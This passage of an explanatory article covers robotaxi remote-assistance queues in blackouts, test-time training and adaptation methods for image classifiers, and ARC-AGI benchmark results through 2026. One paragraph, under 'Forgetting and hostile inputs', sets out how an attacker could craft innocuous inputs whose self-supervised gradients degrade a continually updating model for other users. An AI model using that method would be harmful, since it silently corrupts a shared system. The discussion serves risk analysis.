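Human assistance works well as long as few cars need it at the same time. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. They can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 arrive a minute and the assistants are idle most of the time. Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a blackout and each sends a request every four minutes. Those cars alone send 200 requests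 a minute, which is more than the assistants can answer, so the queue grows. Once 280 cars are waiting, the next one waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage in the regulator's figures.

Whether a car should request a check before crossing a junction depends partly on how long the reply will take. A ten-second wait does almost no harm, so the car may as well request a check even when its software rates the crossing as almost certainly safe. A ten-minute wait blocks the junction, and the risk to an ambulance stuck behind the car may be greater than the small risk the check removes. A fixed rule to request a check whenever confidence is low doesn't account for this. A better rule would factor in the queue for checks and keep the junction clear while the car still has room to move.

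Stopped robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco outage. An assistant might have to free one car before advice to another is any use, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste the assistants' time.

### Fireworks and floods

Waymo had more trouble in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when dozens of its cars stalled in the crowds and traffic after the fireworks. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them away (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union says the cars behind "turn into paperweights" when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do.

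On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area and at least two cars got stuck. This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Withdrawing cars before they need help is the response Koopman had wanted during the blackout. It works even if the cars can't recognise a flood, but it depends on advance warning, which is possible for a storm but not for a substation fire.

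Neither event was a power cut, so neither tested the blackout software. Waymo reports that, in ordinary traffic, its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure is an average over many miles, so a few bad evenings barely change it. Similarly, a weather model can miss every temperature record and still have a good average score.

### Rehearsing the rare evening

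Developers can also generate situations that their recordings lack. A world model learns to predict how a scene will develop, usually from recorded video and sensor data, and can then produce scenes that no car has driven through. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive environments. For rare events such as a tornado, Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Baidu presented its own world model, Apollo World, in November.

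Generated scenes can contain errors that the driving model then learns, as can the simulated storms that researchers propose adding to weather models' training data. A world model trained mostly on scenes with working traffic signals may poorly simulate how people drive when the signals fail. Someone also has to think of the scenario, or the software has to find it, before it can be generated.

A generated scene of a junction with a dark signal would have tested a situation that Waymo's cars could mostly handle already. To reproduce the failure of 20 December, a simulation would need hundreds of cars sending requests to a limited number of assistants, with cars blocking one another and dispatchers ringing the hotline. Much of this could be simulated with a model of the queue and the traffic, without realistic video. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor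 who studies robotaxis, and a co-author proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Koopman suggested drills at Waymo's test sites with city officials present, which would also train the people who answer the phone.

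## Models that keep training on unfamiliar inputs

The robotaxis at dark signals relied on people, but a model can also try to recover without help by training on the unfamiliar input before it answers. Researchers call this test-time training. Self-supervised objectives make it possible because they need no labels. The method doesn't need a detector for unfamiliar inputs, since the model can train on every input.

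### Learning from a rotated picture

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built an image classifier that splits in two. Its early layers, with weights θₑ, feed one branch that names the object (weights θₘ) and another that solves a self-supervised task (weights θₛ). In that task, software turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the branch predicts the angle. The method has five steps:

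1. Before deployment, train the whole network on labelled photographs to lower the sum of the two losses, lₘ(x, y; θₘ, θₑ) + lₛ(x; θₛ, θₑ).
2. When a new picture x arrives, make randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it.
3. Take ten gradient steps that lower the rotation loss on these copies, each changing the shared layers by θₑ ← θₑ − η∇lₛ, where η is the step size.
4. Name the object, using the changed shared layers and the original θₘ.
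5. Discard the changes before the next picture.

An online version takes one step per picture and skips the last instruction, so the changes build up.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and compared them with a network that had the same two-task training but stayed fixed after deployment. At the highest severity, the online version cut the error rate by more than 24 percentage points for three types of noise and by 38 for pixelation, and its error rate was never more than 0.2 points higher than the fixed network's. On undamaged photographs, training on each picture separately gave an error rate about 0.2 points lower than the fixed network's.

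The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that researchers collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. Classifiers make about twice as many errors on it as on CIFAR-10, although people notice no difference between the two sets. Test-time training lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10.1 from 16.7% to 15.9%.

### When the two tasks agree

It isn't obvious that practice at guessing angles should help a network recognise a frog. Whether it does depends on the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights. A small step that lowers the rotation loss changes the recognition loss by about

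Δlₘ ≈ −η ⟨∇lₘ, ∇lₛ⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. Suppose there are two shared weights, η is 0.1 and the recognition gradient is (2, 1). If the rotation gradient is (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and the recognition loss falls by about 0.3. If the rotation gradient is (−1, 1), the inner product is −1 and the recognition loss rises by about 0.1.

Sun and colleagues proved that for smooth, convex losses with bounded gradients, a small enough step always helps when the inner product is above some positive number. Deep networks' losses are not convex, so they also measured the relationship on 75 test sets, covering the 15 kinds of damage at five severity levels. The average inner product correlated at 0.93 with the improvement from test-time training and at 0.89 with the improvement from the online version.

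The condition explains when the method works, but a deployed system can't check it because computing ∇lₘ requires the correct answer, which the system doesn't have.

A person can sometimes see that training on the self-supervised task is unlikely to help with the main task. In a test on video frames, the method raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes unchanged. Many of the aeroplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which revealed the angle. Others showed a plane against an empty sky, where even a person often couldn't tell which way up the picture was.

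### Hidden patches instead of angles

Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, replaced the rotation task with the hidden-patch task of the masked autoencoder. For each new picture, the encoder f and the decoder g (the network that fills in missing pixels) train on that picture alone:

f_x, g_x = argmin l(g(f(mask(x))), x)

Here mask(x) is the picture with 75% of its patches hidden, and l is the squared error. The system takes 20 gradient steps, each on a batch of 128 masks. The updated encoder then processes the complete picture, and a classifier identifies the object. Afterward, the system restores the original weights.

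The classifier has to work with features that are also good for filling in patches. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore froze the pretrained encoder while training the classifier on it. When they instead fine-tuned the two together, the encoder specialised in recognition, and test-time training then removed the features the classifier relied on.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs with the most severe level of damage. The averages cover all 15 kinds.

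| Damage | Fixed, encoder frozen in training | Fixed, encoder fine-tuned | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.4% | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| Glass blur | 18.4% | 15.7% | 36.9% |
| Pixelation | 49.7% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Low contrast | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Brightness | 68.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |
| Average | 32.1% | 34.4% | 43.3% |

The fine-tuned model is the fairer baseline, because a developer who didn't plan to use test-time training would probably choose it. Compared with that model, the average gain is about 9 points instead of 11, which is still large for a method whose only example of the damage is the picture it must classify.

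But the method takes a lot of computation, since the network processes thousands of masked copies to give one answer. It also helps mainly with covariate shift, where familiar things look different. It changes the encoder but not the list of classes, so a fish that isn't in any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes still gets one of their names.

It is also impossible to tell from a single picture when to stop training. With AdamW, a common optimiser, accuracy on damaged pictures eventually fell as training continued, and finding the best stopping point would have required labelled examples of the damage. The researchers used plain gradient descent with momentum instead, because accuracy kept improving past 20 steps.

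*Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) uses video to train the model to predict the next frame instead of rebuilding the current one. The prediction is then compared with the actual next frame, which the camera records a moment later.

### Certain and wrong

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the extra task. It adapts a classifier by making its predictions more confident, adjusting only the scale and shift settings in the network's normalisation layers. The loss is the entropy H(p) of the predicted probabilities, averaged over a batch of new inputs. It has the same formula as semantic entropy, with classes in place of groups of answers. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. If most of the classifier's top guesses are right, the adjustments that make it more confident in them can also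 correct some of the wrong ones. However, the classifier also becomes more confident in wrong guesses, because the loss doesn't depend on which class is correct.

The loss also has a trivial solution. A network that answers "cat" with 100% certainty for every picture has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, but with 1,000 equally common classes it would be right only 0.1% of the time. DINO's pretraining has to prevent the same kind of collapse. The rotation task doesn't reward collapse, because its four angles are equally common. The best constant answer is 25% for each angle, which gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the network can only do better by using the picture.

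One remedy is to reward variety across the batch:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average of the N predictions. Four certain answers of "cat" score 0, while two certain cats and two certain dogs score −0.69, which is better. But this assumes that the inputs really are varied. A camera pointed at a flock of sheep for an hour should give the same answer every time, and this loss would push the model away from it.

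Collapse can take a long time to appear. In *RDumb* (2023), Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose damage kept changing. All but one of the methods, including some designed to be stable, eventually did worse than a model that had not adapted. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked as well as the more elaborate methods, or better. The 2019 experiments could not have shown this late collapse, because each stream ended after at most 50,000 images, and accuracy on damaged ImageNet images was still rising at that point.

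Resets limit the long-run decline in accuracy, but they also discard anything useful the model has learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, and notes that one fixed interval between resets is unlikely to suit every case. It also finds the long-run decline without simulated damage, on renditions such as paintings. It finds the same decline in newer methods that use a running average of the weights as a teacher, although that average should in theory keep them stable. The paper's remedy performs about as well as resets and doesn't require choosing an interval.

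### Forgetting and hostile inputs

A model that keeps its updates may lose what it learned before deployment. Sun and colleagues consider this loss harmless in their setting and possibly useful. The online version of their method had lower error than a competing method on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, even though the competing method had trained on the whole unlabelled test set in advance. They attribute this to the competing method needing a representation that suits both clean and damaged pictures, while the online version could forget clean ones.

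That reasoning holds while the conditions last. If a car's vision model adapts to fog for an hour and the fog then lifts, the model is badly fitted to the clear road. The online method can adapt back, since clear pictures also supply a training signal, but a car can't wait thousands of frames for that to happen. Sun and colleagues limit the online version to conditions that stay the same or change smoothly.

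Persistent updates also make the model easier to attack. A hostile picture can mislead a model with frozen weights only about that picture, but when updates persist, anyone who sends inputs is also choosing training data. An attacker who can estimate the gradients could exploit the agreement condition by looking for harmless-looking pictures whose self-supervised gradient points against the recognition gradient, so that every step makes the model worse for other users. Because the inputs have no labels, the damage could go unnoticed.

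Methods that adapt to a batch, such as Tent, have the same weakness within the batch, because one person's pictures affect the model's outputs for another's. Restoring the weights after each input, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, confines the effect to the attacker's own query, but the model then retains nothing from earlier unfamiliar inputs.

### Puzzles with new rules

Noise and fog leave the task unchanged, but each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, sets a new task. In ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Language models that answered directly, without extended reasoning, did poorly even as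 they got larger.

In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used each puzzle's example pairs as a small training set for a language model, a method called test-time training. If a puzzle has three pairs, hiding each output in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and mirroring the grids turns these into 24, and swapping colours gives many more. The model trains briefly on these practice puzzles by adjusting a small set of added weights used only for the original puzzle. It then solves several transformed versions of the real question and chooses its final answer by a vote among the results.

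With this method, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1's public validation puzzles. Accuracy was up to six times that of models that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and found three parts necessary: earlier fine-tuning on similar puzzles, the format of the practice puzzles and their transformations, and separate training for each puzzle. The earlier fine-tuning takes place before deployment, so the success was not due only to learning from the unfamiliar input.

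Test-time training also reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in that year's ARC Prize contest. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, scoring 24% with a model of 4 billion weights. NVIDIA credits synthetic puzzles and careful engineering as well as test-time training. The third-placed entry, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also describes as a heavily engineered test-time-training system, scored 12.64%, so the technique alone does not explain the ranking.

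Very small networks isolate the effect better because they have no pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights at test time, on the example pairs of all the puzzles with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2's.

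### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, with fewer actions earning more. People could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

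Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored under 1% in the spring. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) lists the scores as of early December.

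| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

A November report had put Fable 5.2 at 79%. The standard setup is the same for every company's models. The adapted setup uses features a company built for its own models, mainly to preserve their earlier reasoning.

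### What caused the rise

The models may learn a game within the prompt, their developers may have trained them on similar games, or their weights may change during the test. These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers use the term "test-time adaptation" for both weight updates and lengthy reasoning before an answer, which makes the explanations harder to tell apart.

Learning within the prompt has the clearest support. Talkie picked up scraps of Python from example programs in its prompt, without any change to its weights. OpenAI found that the official setup for ARC-AGI-3 deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history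 and continues from the summary. The score on the public games nearly tripled, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Both runs used the same model, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gap. On the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Its compact notes included the position of each object, what each control did and which moves remained. In a third setup, ARC Prize let the model run code, and in one maze game it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

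This kind of learning is much safer in a game than test-time training on a photograph, because each move produces a new frame that tests the model's prediction. If the model has the wrong theory about the rules, it will soon predict a frame that doesn't match. It gets no such correction from a blurred picture or from a false news report about an event after its training cutoff.

Context settings cannot explain why the standard score rose from under 1% to 70% or more, because the rise happened between models. Training on similar tasks is a plausible explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this had already happened with the two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The paper's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep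 Think, when given grids of bare numbers, referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

The foundation tried to make this harder with ARC-AGI-3 by keeping most of the games private and requiring each to differ from the others and from existing video games. That rules out memorised solutions, but a developer could still train a model to be good at small puzzle games in general. The published accounts of the scores don't describe the training data, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise in scores the training data explains.

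Weight updates have the least support. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize mentions any for the leading models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong contest entry, built on an open-weight Qwen model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents try short sequences of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. The system doesn't update its weights on the test games, although one version uses weights from earlier reinforcement learning. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its mid-year prize to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools made its system worse.

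Test-time training was therefore important in the 2024 and 2025 contests, but there is no public evidence that it caused the commercial models' scores to rise on ARC-AGI-3.

### Notes or new weights

OpenAI already uses the methods it applied to the games in its products. ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, retain their reasoning and compact long conversations, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. Updating a language model's weights as it works is still mostly limited to research and contests. Saved notes have a practical advantage over weight updates because a person can read and delete them.

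Notes have a limit of their own, though. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared the two approaches on a stream of 200 puzzles built from 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules, each of which returned eight times with new grids. A model could pay one point for an example or a wrong answer, and a failure cost 16. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and tested it on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 puzzles with rules that it hadn't met. They measured the share of the cost that experience had saved,

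S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the average cost after the stream and U₀ the cost for the same system with its memory wiped. If the cost falls from 50% of the maximum to 35.5%, S is 29%.

| What the system kept | Model | Saved on rules it had met | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples it had paid for | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| One program per rule | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| Notes, with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
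| Updated weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

Stored programs and guided notes were very useful when a rule reappeared, but their benefit on new rules was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the updated weights clearly helped with new rules. This fits the idea that notes record the answer to a particular problem, while training changes how the model approaches any problem.

Qwen3.5-9B learned from the unfamiliar inputs by imitating the replies of GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried two versions without that teacher. One used reinforcement learning and the other trained the model on its own output, but neither succeeded.

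They also let two or four users, each with different puzzles, share one set of weights. The greater variety of puzzles improved results on new rules. But anything the model learns from one user's puzzles, right or wrong, also affects its answers to the others.
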